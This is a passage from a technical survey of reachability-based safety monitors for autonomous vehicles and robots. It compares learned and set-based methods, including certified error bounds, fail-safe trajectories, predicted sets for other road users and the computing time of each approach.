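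Derajić and colleagues tested their method on a slow mobile robot with three state variables and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. Its planner has a horizon of about a second and requires the last planned state to have a non-negative V. A large network takes two maps, 0.4 seconds apart, of distances to the predicted obstacles and outputs the weights of a small network with 4,519 parameters, which the planner can evaluate many times in each cycle. The 40,000 training examples came from a grid solver, which took about 20 hours on two graphics cards.

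In 100 simulated scenes, the robot avoided collisions more often with this planner than with any competing planner, at every planning horizon. No planner avoided all collisions. The obstacles moved faster than the robot and sometimes reversed direction, while every planner treated their velocity as constant.

In tests on a real robot, with pedestrians deliberately crossing its path, the residual method completed all ten trials without a collision. A planner that used only the distance l completed four of ten, and each of two other standard methods completed seven. The residual method took 4.2 milliseconds to plan on average, compared with 2.9 for the distance check. Its advantage over the distance check is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that it outperforms either of the other methods is weaker. If it and one of those methods were equally good, three failures across their 20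 trials would all fall on the other method about one time in ten.

The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes which guarantees of the exact function do not carry over to the learned one. The safe set is guaranteed to exclude only obstacles the robot has detected, at the positions it predicts for them. This does not cover a pedestrian hidden behind a van or one who suddenly turns. Outside the obstacles, the network can underestimate R, so a positive V does not prove that a safe control exists. The planner may also find a valid plan in one cycle and none in the next, because the safe set changes with every new prediction. Derajić adds that accurate values alone do not establish any of these properties, since even a small error can move the boundary of the safe set.

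### Pushing the remaining errors to the safe side

The residual design guarantees that the predicted V never exceeds l, but it does not constrain how V changes as the car moves. Suppose V also never decreases along the car's path under the best control and the worst disturbance. A car that starts with a positive V then keeps it positive, and because V never exceeds l, the car stays clear of every obstacle until the end of the horizon. Whether the prediction meets this second condition depends on training.

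*ConDR* trains the rate of change of V towards a small positive number ε, rather than towards zero as DeepReach does, and penalises a shortfall more heavily than an excess. Another term in the loss discourages the network from marking every state as dangerous. If a network met the ε target exactly, its V would never exceed the true V and would fall below it by at most ε times the remaining time.

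A trained network meets the condition only approximately. In the tests, it violated the original condition at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled points, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach. In a pursuit with six state variables, the share of dangerous states marked as safe fell from 1.23 to 0.06 per cent. Collisions fell much less, from 9.8 per cent of runs with DeepReach to 7.8 per cent, when the vehicle faced a learned pursuer from starting states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. The filter took over only once V had reached zero, which left no room for error.

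*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) extends the idea to obstacles that change during the drive. The network receives the positions and sizes of up to six discs that represent obstacles near the car. It can ignore more distant ones because the car could not get close enough to them within the horizon. If more than six discs are nearby, the program replaces pairs of them with larger discs that cover both. This can shrink the exact safe set but never adds a dangerous state to it.

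Jang and Xiao compared their network with six others, including a safety filter by Derajić that uses the residual design. They retrained the filter on their own obstacles and converted its inputs. In every scene, the filter marked some dangerous states as safe, and up to 2.7 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision. Their own network marked no dangerous states as safe, within the accuracy of the reference grid, and had no collisions in the nine settings with at most six discs nearby. It failed in some of the more crowded settings. A query takes about a millisecond on one processor thread. They claim no formal soundness, because they tested the condition on the motion but did not prove it. Their model also includes no disturbances.

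### Proving an error bound before the drive

A solver can prove how closely a network meets the conditions at every state, not just at sampled points. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, do this once, before the network goes into use. Let V̂ be the learned value function, T the end of the horizon and H the Hamiltonian from the earlier section. The solver has to establish two bounds:

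```
| V̂(x, T) − l(x) |  ≤  ε₁              for every x
| ∂V̂/∂t + min{0, H(x, t)} |  ≤  ε₂     for every x and t
```

The second line is another way of writing the Hamilton-Jacobi condition, with an allowed error of ε₂. Since V̂ is off by at most ε₁ at the end of the horizon, and the error in its rate of change adds at most ε₂ per second,

| V̂(x, t) − V(x, t) | ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ (T − t).

A monitor that treats every state with V̂ at or below this bound as dangerous is sound under the model and needs no solver during the drive.

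Solanki and colleagues also use dReal. No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind exactly, so dReal allows a small numerical tolerance. Its counterexamples may therefore be spurious, but if it finds none, the bound holds. When it finds one, the program trains the network further, drawing 10 per cent of the new samples from states near the counterexample, and repeats the check. Their main example has two variables, position and speed, with acceleration as the control. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

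| Total error bound over one second | Solver time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 | counterexample |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 | counterexample |

More training could not bring the error below 0.2187, so 0.243 remained the best proven bound. This is a wide margin for the problem. The starting disc is the set of points where x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 is at most zero, and raising that limit to 0.243 increases the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86 and its area by about half.

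The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) makes the proof easier by shrinking the candidate safe set before the solver examines it. It then refines the network using the solver's results. The method also learns the equations of motion from data, so the proof applies to the real vehicle only if the learned equations describe it accurately enough.

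### What the guarantees cost

| Method | Solver time during the drive | Cost in caution | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | up to 0.7 s per check | about 1% of certificates fail | 3 variables |
| Derajić and colleagues | none | no added margin | 3 variables |
| *ConDR* | none | rejects 0.65% of safe states in the six-variable pursuit (DeepReach: 0.32%) | 13 variables |
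| Jang and Xiao | none | rejects up to 3.3% of safe states for a car with at most six discs nearby, and 21% for a drone among dense obstacles | 10 variables |
| Solanki and colleagues | none, after about 3 hours of training and proofs | treats values up to 0.243 as dangerous | 2 variables |

The methods that scale to ten or more variables prove only that the trained network's safe set excludes known obstacles. The method from Derajić and colleagues is limited by the grid solver that produces its training data, which Derajić says can handle about five or six variables.

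Abate et al. and Solanki et al. use the same solver on very different formulas. The formula in Solanki et al. has to include the whole network and its derivatives, so every additional neuron makes the proof harder. With 16 neurons, the proof of the tightest bound took more than an hour and a half, and the networks in *ConDR* have three layers of 512 neurons. In Abate et al.'s method, the solver receives only the polynomial that MetaNN returns, so MetaNN can be any size.

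For a six-variable car model like that of Fan and colleagues, the polynomial would still be short, with 28 coefficients, but the equations of motion would be longer and the solver would have to search six dimensions instead of three. FOSSIL would also have to find thousands of certificates for the training data, and Abate and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on how well such a tool scales.

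## From a predicted set to a driving decision

The monitor has to turn the numbers from a learned reachability function into a decision. The network of Fan and colleagues, for example, gives a lower and an upper limit for each of a vehicle's six variables at every time step. Only the two position coordinates and the heading determine which ground the vehicle covers at that moment, so the monitor drops the other three variables, adds the vehicle's shape and compares the resulting area with the areas that other road users may occupy.

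### The area a vehicle may occupy

Suppose the ego vehicle is 3.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The predicted box for one second ahead puts its centre 8.8 to 11.2 m along the road and within 0.4 m of the middle of its lane, with a heading within five degrees of the road's direction. A rectangle of this size, turned by an angle θ, extends the following distances from its centre:

```
along the road:    1.75 cos θ + 0.9 sin θ
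across the road:   1.75 sin θ + 0.9 cos θ
```

Both distances grow as θ rises to five degrees, reaching 1.82 m and 1.05 m. The occupied area therefore runs from 6.98 to 13.02 m along the road and extends 1.45 m to either side of the middle of the lane.

A second car of the same size is in the lane to the left. Its centre is 9 to 15 m along the road and 2.7 to 3.3 m to the left of the ego lane's middle, and its heading is equally uncertain. Two rectangles aligned with the road overlap only if their ranges overlap both along the road and across it. The ranges overlap along the road, since the second car's area runs from 7.18 to 16.82 m. Across the road, its area begins at 2.7 − 1.05 = 1.65 m, which leaves a gap of 20 cm, so this step is safe. If both headings were uncertain by ten degrees, each car would extend 1.19 m sideways. The areas would then overlap by 8 cm and the step would be classified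 as unsafe, even though the positions are as certain as before.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff cover their test car with three overlapping circles of radius 1.4 m instead of a rectangle. A circle has the same outline at every heading, so the check needs only the positions of the three centres. The car is 2.17 m wide, so the circles stick out 32 cm on either side.

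The monitor repeats the test at every step, but two vehicles can meet between steps. Suppose two cars of the size above cross at right angles, both at 10 m/s. Each occupies part of the square where their paths cross for 0.53 seconds. If one arrives 0.45 seconds after the other, their areas overlap for 0.08 seconds, and checks 0.2 seconds apart would miss this overlap in 60 per cent of cases. Pek and colleagues avoid such misses by testing the union of all areas over each interval. A cruder remedy is to extend each area at both the front and rear by the distance the car can travel in half a step, here 1 m. *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance* (2024) addresses the same problem.

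### Sets for other road users

The monitor doesn't have other road users' plans, so its predictions depend on assumptions about how they will move. The most cautious assumption is that only physical limits constrain them. Pek and colleagues allow vehicles an acceleration of 8 m/s², so a car can deviate from a constant-speed forecast by up to ½ × 8 × t² metres after t seconds.

| Time ahead | Largest deviation | Area, if the car can accelerate in any direction |
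|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 2 s | 16 m | 804 m² |
| 3 s | 36 m | 4,072 m² |

The last area is more than half a football pitch, before adding the car's own size. False alarms begin much earlier. Two cars 1.8 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, are 1.7 m apart. Under this limit, the neighbour's set crosses that gap in 0.65 seconds, so a monitor that looked one second ahead would raise an alarm whenever another car drove alongside.

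Pek and colleagues therefore add traffic rules. They assume that vehicles do not reverse in a lane, that they stop accelerating at a set speed, and that they change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. As in Althoff and Dolan's test drives, the program drops a rule for any road user who breaks it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as everyone else behaves lawfully, though someone who breaks the law may still hit it.

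The assumed acceleration limits matter as much as the rules. In their road tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s². This reduces the deviation after three seconds to 22.5 m, from 36 m at a limit of 8 m/s², but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² would leave the set. Both papers limit pedestrians to 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person standing at the kerb needs 2.3 seconds to reach a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, whereas most people reach it within a step or two.

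Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn each driver's range of behaviour on the road. Their program stores the observed accelerations, along and across the road, as an ellipse. When a new acceleration falls outside, the program enlarges the ellipse just enough to include it. It then uses this range of accelerations to propagate the driver's reachable set, encloses the result in an ellipsoid at each step and adds the vehicles' shapes.

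The planner computes two trajectories together. The nominal trajectory avoids the other cars assuming they keep their speed, and the contingency trajectory avoids their whole reachable sets. Both cover the next four seconds and must be the same for the first 0.4 seconds, so the car can follow the efficient nominal trajectory while keeping the contingency available. One planning cycle takes 34 milliseconds on average.

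The main test replays a motorway scene in which a car pauses during a lane change and then cuts in abruptly. Yang and colleagues varied the initial gap in 11 steps and ran each version three times.

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed forecast only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Fixed range of ±3 m/s², two trajectories | 0 | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
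| Learned range, one trajectory | 0 | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Learned range, two trajectories | 0 | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

The learned ranges alone did not make the car faster, since the single-trajectory planner, an earlier method with a different solver, used the same ranges and was the slowest of all. The full method was almost as fast as the planner that ignores uncertainty. It had no collisions in 33 runs, but that rules out only collision rates above about 9 per cent, and all 33 runs replay the same scene.

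The guarantee is weakest when a driver does something new. In the tests, the ellipse initially covered accelerations of only ±0.2 m/s² along the road, a range deliberately chosen to be too small. This allows for a deviation of 10 cm after one second, but a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² deviates by 2.5 m. The program enlarges the set once it observes the braking, but the proof for normal driving holds only if such updates are more than one planning horizon (four seconds here) apart, so it doesn't cover the unexpected behavior that the monitor is meant to catch. Starting from the physical limits would restore the guarantee but also bring back the large sets.

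Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, reduce the computation by asking only how far another vehicle can move towards the ego vehicle. They use a linear model x′ = Ax + Bu in which the matrices A and B are uncertain. A standard solver encloses the motion of every permitted model, whereas their method computes the reachable set for only one. To select that model, the method first chooses the A that carries the starting set furthest towards the ego vehicle. It then tries the four extreme versions of B and keeps the one that lets the controls push furthest in that direction.

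For a small model car, computing the reach in one direction took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full set, so the method saves no time when three or more directions must be checked. In the directions reported, the result reached up to 4.8 per cent less far than the full enclosure, for example 1.72 m instead of 1.81 m, so it is not an over-approximation. The planner in the simulation adds a margin of 28 cm, which more than covers this gap.

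A harder problem is that the direction points to the ego vehicle's current position. At 1.05 m/s, the ego vehicle will move 1.7 m by the end of the 1.65-second horizon. Another vehicle heading for that later position may leave the selected set sideways, because the set can be much narrower than the full set in that direction. Replanning every 0.4 seconds reduces this risk. The simulation had two other vehicles, and Das and Ornik do not report a collision rate.

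### What a missing five per cent means on the road

Recall measures the share of the reference area that the prediction covers, so at constant recall the error in metres grows as the horizon gets longer. This matters because collisions depend on distance. If the prediction misses 5 per cent of an area 4 m long, all at the front edge, the monitor overlooks a strip 0.2 m deep. A car braking at 8 m/s² with 0.2 m too little room to stop hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 0.2), or about 1.8 m/s. After two seconds, the set for a driver of unknown intentions can be 20 m long. Five per cent of that is 1 m, which raises the impact speed to 4 m/s.

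Adding the vehicle's shape also changes the percentage missed. In the worked example, the range of positions is 2.4 m long and the occupied area is 6.04 m long. If the predicted front edge is 12 cm too far back, the prediction misses 5 per cent of the range of positions but 2 per cent of the occupied area. Recall figures for positions are therefore not comparable with those for occupied areas.

Average recall does not show how bad the worst prediction is or which part of the reachable set is missing. It is 0.95 if every prediction misses 5 per cent of the area, but also if nine predictions in ten are perfect and the tenth misses half the area, which is 2 m of the length of a 4 m set. When the obstacle is ahead, a strip missing from the front of the set may matter, while the same strip missing from the rear does not.

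Even at the front, an error of 0.2 m changes the verdict only if the reference area overlaps the obstacle by less than 0.2 m. As with the road edge in Fan and colleagues' test, such close cases are rare in random runs. A planner can make them common if it tries plans until the monitor accepts one, because it will often choose a plan that only just passes. Pek and Althoff schedule the emergency manoeuvre to start at the last moment their check allows. The error could then change the verdict much more often than in random traffic.

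The margin must cover the largest shortfall, in metres, that the developer wants to guard against, not the average shortfall. If the network predicts the sets of both vehicles and each may be 0.2 m short, the margin between them must be 0.4 m. A car at 20 m/s covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, but it is almost a quarter of the 1.7 m gap between two cars side by side. Separate margins for the front and the sides therefore cause fewer false alarms than a single margin large enough for both.

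### Keeping a safe response available

An "unsafe" verdict is useful only if the fallback controller can still do something safe. Pek and Althoff therefore check where the planned motion leads as well as whether it is collision-free. They call a state invariably safe if the car can avoid collisions indefinitely from there. Computing all such states is too slow, so they use two distances that are sufficient. The first is the distance the car needs to brake behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. The second is the distance it needs to swerve into a free neighbouring lane.

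For a stationary obstacle, the braking distance is v²/(2a) + vδ, where δ is the reaction time, and the swerving distance is v × (√(2d/a) + δ), where d is the sideways distance to the next lane. With a = 8 m/s², δ = 0.3 s and d = 3.5 m, a car at 10 m/s needs 9.3 m to brake and 12.4 m to swerve. At 20 m/s, it needs 31 m to brake but 24.7 m to swerve. Above about 15 m/s, the car can therefore wait longer to swerve than to brake.

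As in the framework of Pek and colleagues, the car follows a plan only if it has a verified fail-safe trajectory attached. The program attaches this trajectory at the last invariably safe state of the planned motion. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, so under the assumptions it has a safe response from the first cycle on.

Other systems use a similar scheme. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory, which the verifier checks against the areas other traffic could occupy in the worst case. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose manoeuvres and, in parallel, computes fail-safe solutions that end in an invariably safe state.

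A learned reachability function would weaken this argument. If it predicts too small a set when the program verifies a fail-safe trajectory, the stored trajectory may be unsafe, and the car may have to rely on it for several seconds.

Pek and Althoff tested their method in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they deliberately used a planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW before it hit the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s².

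### Switching too late or too often

A delay can do more damage than a small error in the set. At 20 m/s, a car travels 4 m in 0.2 seconds. If it starts braking 0.2 seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, compared with 1.8 m/s for the 0.2 m strip. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) counts an alarm as successful only if it comes before the collision is unavoidable. When the alarm had to come half a second or a second earlier still, the measures it compared generally caught fewer of the dangerous cases.

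Longer prediction horizons and larger sets give earlier alarms but also more false ones. False alarms cause needless braking, which is uncomfortable and can surprise the driver behind. Near the boundary between a safe and an unsafe verdict, control can switch back and forth if the program returns it as soon as a single predicted set is clear, as in Abdu-Hekal's racing simulation.

According to Althoff in the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives of 17 km each in real traffic in and around Munich, then treated the human driver's controls as the plan to verify. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) would have triggered the fail-safe trajectory. They judged 47 of these interventions justified, 26 of them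 because the driver was following too closely.

The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 cases, the program lacked the right-of-way rules, so it allowed for an oncoming car turning across the BMW's path. Another 14 occurred because the solver failed to find a trajectory, and seven because a car drove off the edge of the map into a parking area and the program then assumed that car could go anywhere. A perfect reachable set would not have prevented the solver failures or supplied the missing rules. Several failed checks can belong to one intervention. The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the BMW by 30 per cent.

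A planner can reduce interventions by anticipating them. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one value function both to steer the planner away from states in which another driver could force a collision and to correct the command just before the car executes it. If no command satisfies the safety condition for every nearby vehicle, DualShield relaxes the condition at a high penalty, so the correction does not guarantee safety.

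### Counting the escape routes that remain

A monitor can also directly estimate how many safe responses the car has left. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, trained a network to do this. Its input is a stack of bird's-eye images showing the drivable area and the other road users at successive moments, along with the ego car's speed and acceleration. The images of future moments rely on a forecast of how the other road users will move. The network divides the surroundings into a grid and classifies each cell as reachable or not. A conventional planner supplied the training labels by testing whether the car could reach each cell safely in the time allowed.

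Here, overestimating the reachable set is the dangerous error, because a cell wrongly marked as reachable is an escape route that does not exist. Precision is therefore the important measure. It was 0.96 on simulated scenes but 0.83 on recorded traffic, where about one in six cells marked as reachable was actually unreachable. Recall was 0.97 on simulated scenes and 0.87 on recorded traffic.

To rank the other road users, the program removes each one from the images in turn and counts how many cells become reachable:

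threat = (cells reachable without this road user − cells reachable now) / (cells reachable on an empty road)

Suppose the car could reach 40 cells on an empty road but can reach only 10 now. If removing the lorry ahead raises the number to 30, the lorry's score is 0.5. If removing a car on the left raises it to 14, that car's score is 0.1. The scores can mislead when two vehicles block the same cells, because removing only one of them frees no cells, so both score zero. Jha and colleagues therefore also compute a score for the whole scene, which is 0.75 here. In the recorded traffic, at least 90 per cent of road users scored zero.

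The ranking requires a separate calculation for every road user. By the measure Jha and colleagues use, the network cut the time for each calculation from 2.37 seconds to 5.7 milliseconds, a factor of 414.

Jha and colleagues then used the scene's score as part of the reward for training a controller that can override a self-driving program. In 1,000 simulated variants of a close cut-in, the program crashed 565 times on its own and 128 times with the controller. While driving, the controller receives camera images rather than the network's grid, so the experiment supports using the score as a training signal but does not test the network as a monitor. They add that the score treats all reachable cells as equally safe and that they had not tested the controller outside simulation.

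## How much time a network saves

Jha and colleagues report a speedup of 414 times and Fan and colleagues report one of about 100 times, but each figure comes from comparing a network with one slow program. A developer choosing a monitor needs a comparison with the fastest sound method that can do the same job. Several set-based methods already run within a monitor's deadline, and some finish a check sooner than Fan and colleagues' network.

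### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two programs are comparable if they use the same equations of motion and time horizon, run on the same processor, and return sets of the same shape and similar tightness. The time per step means little by itself because programs use steps of different lengths. Althoff and Dolan divide one second into 100 steps and Fan and colleagues divide it into five, so if each step took the same time to compute, Althoff and Dolan's check would take 20 times as long over the same horizon. A fair test measures the time for the complete check, including any conversion of the sets and the comparison with obstacles.

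The shape of the set affects the time saved because more detailed sets take longer to compute. The network of Fan and colleagues outputs a box directly, whereas NNV builds a detailed star set at every step and then reduces it to a box. A fairer comparison would be with a method that computes boxes from the start, provided that its boxes were about as tight.

Programming and hardware can also change the computing time by more than a factor of ten. In Weekly and Bayen's tests, their grid solver ran 5.9 to 17.5 times as fast as an existing library that uses the same numerical scheme, on the same graphics card and with the same number format. Switching their solver from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers made it 21 to 33 times as fast and moved the edge of the computed set by less than one grid cell. The workstation solved the three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second. A Jetson AGX Thor, a small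 computer built for robots, solved it 66 times a second on a grid with about half as many points.

A network's speed-up over "traditional methods" also depends heavily on which method the researchers timed. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a tool for vehicles steered by a neural network, took 1.8 seconds on a benchmark that took its predecessor 7.1 seconds, and it computed tighter sets.

A monitor has to finish by its deadline every time, so its longest running time matters as well as its average. Networks have an advantage here because they do the same arithmetic for every input, while a solver may have to repeat a step or work through more constraints for some inputs. But the operating system and other programs can still delay a network, and the only way to find out by how much is to measure it. Fan and colleagues report averages and spreads but no maximum.

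### The hundredfold gain

For the single car, the network took 0.099 seconds per step and NNV, a traditional reachability tool, took 10.25, or 104 times as long. For the car in front, NNV took about 140 times as long. Fan and colleagues conclude that their method is over 100 times faster than traditional reachability analysis, but NNV is the only traditional tool they timed. They name the graphics card they used for training but not the hardware they used for the timings. If the network ran on a graphics card and NNV on an ordinary processor, part of the speedup comes from the card.

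The speedup is also too small for the monitor. The five steps of a one-second check take about 0.5 seconds in sequence, but the simulated drive updates the car's state every 0.2 seconds. The simulation can be paused until the check finishes, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel 4 m in that time, and half of the second being checked would already have passed. Each step would have to take at most 40 milliseconds for the check to finish within 0.2 seconds, or 10 milliseconds for a planner with a 50-millisecond cycle. The program could start a new check every 0.2 seconds without waiting for the last one, but each result would still arrive half a second late.

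Other vehicles add to the time if the program handles them one after another. At the reported speeds, an ego car and five others would take 2.6 seconds per check. Batching avoids most of this delay because each vehicle's next box depends only on its own present box and controls. A graphics card with enough capacity can therefore process all six together in little more time than one. The same batch could include several candidate plans for the ego car. Fan and colleagues report no batched timings. Batching would not bring the check below about half a second, because the second step needs the result of the first.

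Each step could probably be much shorter, because a tenth of a second is a long time for one pass through eight BERT-style blocks on a modern graphics card. The network does the same arithmetic for both cars, yet a step took 15 milliseconds longer for the single car than for the car in front. That difference must come from the surrounding program or the machine, so a better implementation might cut each step to 40 milliseconds without changing the network.

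A direct predictor does not work through a chain of steps. For their quadrotor, Sun and Mitra report about 0.3 milliseconds per reachable set, roughly 1/330 of the time the car network takes for one step. But the tasks differ, since the quadrotor network predicts only three of eight variables, at one moment. The reported time may also leave out simulating the centre. Going by the tool's default design, the network has only about 5,400 parameters, and it ran on a workstation with two server processors. Predicting sets for five moments would take about 1.5 milliseconds, or less in a batch.

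Fan and colleagues could use this idea. A network that received the starting box and the planned controls for all five steps would have 32 inputs instead of 16, and could return all five boxes in one pass. It would need new training data, because each example would have to cover a whole second, and extending the horizon would require retraining.

### Boxes that improve until the deadline

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues put a set-based monitor on an F1TENTH car steered by various learned controllers. Twenty times a second, the monitor used a four-variable kinematic bicycle model to check the current command over a one-second horizon.

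The program covers the reachable tube with a sequence of boxes. Its first pass uses ten boxes, each covering a tenth of a second. If time remains, it halves the step and starts again with twice as many boxes, which are tighter because each covers less motion. By the fifth pass there are 160 boxes, each covering about 6 milliseconds. Every complete pass gives an over-approximation, so a short deadline makes the sets looser but not unsound. The returns diminish quickly because each pass takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.

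The program must not run out of time in the middle of a pass, because the boxes it has not yet checked might touch an obstacle. Before each pass, it estimates how long the pass will take and stops if the remaining time looks too short. When a box touches an obstacle, the program abandons the pass at once and tries again with a smaller step, in case the box touched the obstacle only because it was larger than necessary.

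On the car's computer, a Jetson TX2, the monitor had 25 milliseconds for each check and took 9 to 11 on average. The longest check in a run took 24 to 32 milliseconds, depending on the controller and the speed. At most 0.07 per cent of checks missed the deadline, or about one every 70 seconds at 20 checks a second. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, up to 1.7 per cent missed it. The program could miss deadlines because it ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run. Musau and colleagues did not derive a worst-case time because the monitor relies on ROS, a framework for robot software, which they consider too dynamic and distributed for an exhaustive search of all possible execution times.

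The averages are also low because most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, so the boxes often touched a wall and ended a pass early. The learned controllers drove only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, and the fallback controller drove the rest. At low speed on a wider simulated track without obstacles, one of these learned controllers drove 94 per cent of the time.

None of the 80 runs on the real car ended in a collision, but 93 of 1,440 simulated runs did. Of these 93 collisions, 53 happened at the highest speed with controllers that had learned by imitation, and a longer horizon prevented those 53. The reachable sets were sound for the model over one second. Nobody had verified the fallback controller, so the car could enter a state from which no manoeuvre would avoid a collision.

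The extended study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, adds moving opponents. It assumes an opponent keeps its speed and direction over the short horizon. This makes the opponent's reachable set small and quick to compute, but the safety verdict doesn't account for an opponent that brakes or swerves.

### Polynomials instead of boxes

Another family of tools represents sets in more detail. *ReachFlow* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor for a self-driving racing car whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor uses a prototype based on the Flow\* library, and it works with any controller because it examines only the car's motion. Flow\* represents sets with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's error. Taylor models can therefore follow curved sets and capture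 how one variable depends on another.

A follow-up paper by Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls computing reachable sets a well-known bottleneck and recommends small starting sets and short horizons, but gives no running times. Under the model, its guarantee covers every trajectory up to the horizon.

Their monitor also does part of the work before the drive, but without a network. A theorem prover establishes once that the car will stay able to reach its next waypoint within a given speed range, provided that an arithmetic condition holds in every cycle. On the road, the program only has to check that condition with the current numbers, which takes almost no time, and the proof covers an unlimited time horizon. However, the proof uses a simple model that leaves out wheel slip, so the condition failed during some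 harmless steering corrections. The model also leaves out the edges of the road. Flow\* therefore checks those and the obstacles, and the fallback controller intervenes only if Flow\* predicts a possible collision.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, timed a related tool, *POLAR-Express*, in a simulation of a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with three state variables. A neural network steered the robot around obstacles that were not present in training. Musau and colleagues hold the current command fixed over the whole horizon, whereas *POLAR-Express* computes, at every control step, the range of commands the network could issue from the states reached so far. It can split the calculations within each layer of the network across several processor threads, but it must run the control steps in order.

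The monitor in the simulation had to run a check every 0.2 seconds. On a laptop, checks of ten control steps met this limit on average, while 15 steps took 0.26 seconds. Polynomials of degree two or three were fast enough for ten steps, but higher degrees were too slow. A longer horizon also made the monitor more conservative, with the fallback controller driving 32 per cent of the time at 30 steps, compared with 27 per cent at ten. A slow monitor is acceptable on the Turtlebot, which moves at most 0.22 m/s, or about 4 cm between checks. A car at 10 m/s would travel 2 m in the same time.

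### A reachable set for each of a thousand plans

Interval methods represent reachable sets as plain boxes and use parallel hardware to compute very many of them. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a model racing car. It draws random control sequences, computes a reachable tube for each, discards any sequence that might take the car off the track and picks the best of the rest.

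Their method treats the lower and upper limits of each variable as the state of a larger system, and simulates that system. This takes about as much computation as simulating two ordinary trajectories. A trajectory can leave an interval only through one of its ends, so the method calculates how fast each limit moves using only the rate at that end. In the earlier example of a decaying quantity, suppose x′ = −x and x starts between 1 and 2. The lower limit initially changes at a rate of −1 and the upper limit at −2, and after one second the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.74, which is exact. A cruder method would use the fastest rate of decrease anywhere in the interval for the lower limit and the slowest for the upper, and would give an interval from −0.81 to 1.91. In more dimensions, the method does the same for each side of the box, but the result is usually not exact.

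The toolbox *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024), written for the computing framework JAX, makes this fast. It converts ordinary functions into versions that work on intervals, compiles them and runs many copies at once on a graphics card.

Gould and colleagues used 1,024 control sequences with 30 steps of 0.02 seconds each. On a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card, the whole planning loop ran almost 60 times a second, advancing about 1.8 million boxes by one step every second. Their car model, like that of Fan and colleagues, has six variables and includes tyre forces. Fan and colleagues trained their network on the same type of card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, looking a full second ahead would take about 28 milliseconds for all 1,024 plans, whereas the network takes about 500 milliseconds for one.

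This does not prove that intervals could replace NNV in the scenarios of Fan and colleagues. The racing car's sets started from a single state, which external cameras measured very precisely, and the only uncertainties were bounded errors in the sideways speed and turning rate. With wider starting sets and uncertain controls, the boxes would grow faster, and nobody has compared their tightness with NNV's on the same car. Without that comparison, which would be easy to run, the hundredfold gain is weak evidence on whether a network is necessary.

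The proof behind the planner covers every disturbance within the assumed bounds. The program follows the proof only approximately, because it does not bound the error of its numerical integration and checks the edges of the track only at the four corners of each box of positions. In simulation, the car crashed in 26 of 540 runs, compared with 141 for the same planner without reachable sets. In 25 of the 26 runs, the car had started so close to the edge that the planner never found a safe plan. The real 1:28-scale car completed more than 35 laps in a row without a collision.

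Gould and colleagues also compared their planner with one that looks up a value function computed in advance on a grid. For a three-variable car, the value function took over 38 hours to compute, and the grid-based planner drove about 6 per cent faster than theirs. For the six-variable car, they had to use a coarser grid, which still took over 115 hours to compute and filled 2.4 gigabytes. The planner using that grid crashed before completing three laps.

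The table lists timings from past runs. The tasks and hardware differ, so these timings can't be used to rank the methods.

| System and method | State variables | Looks ahead | Time per check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
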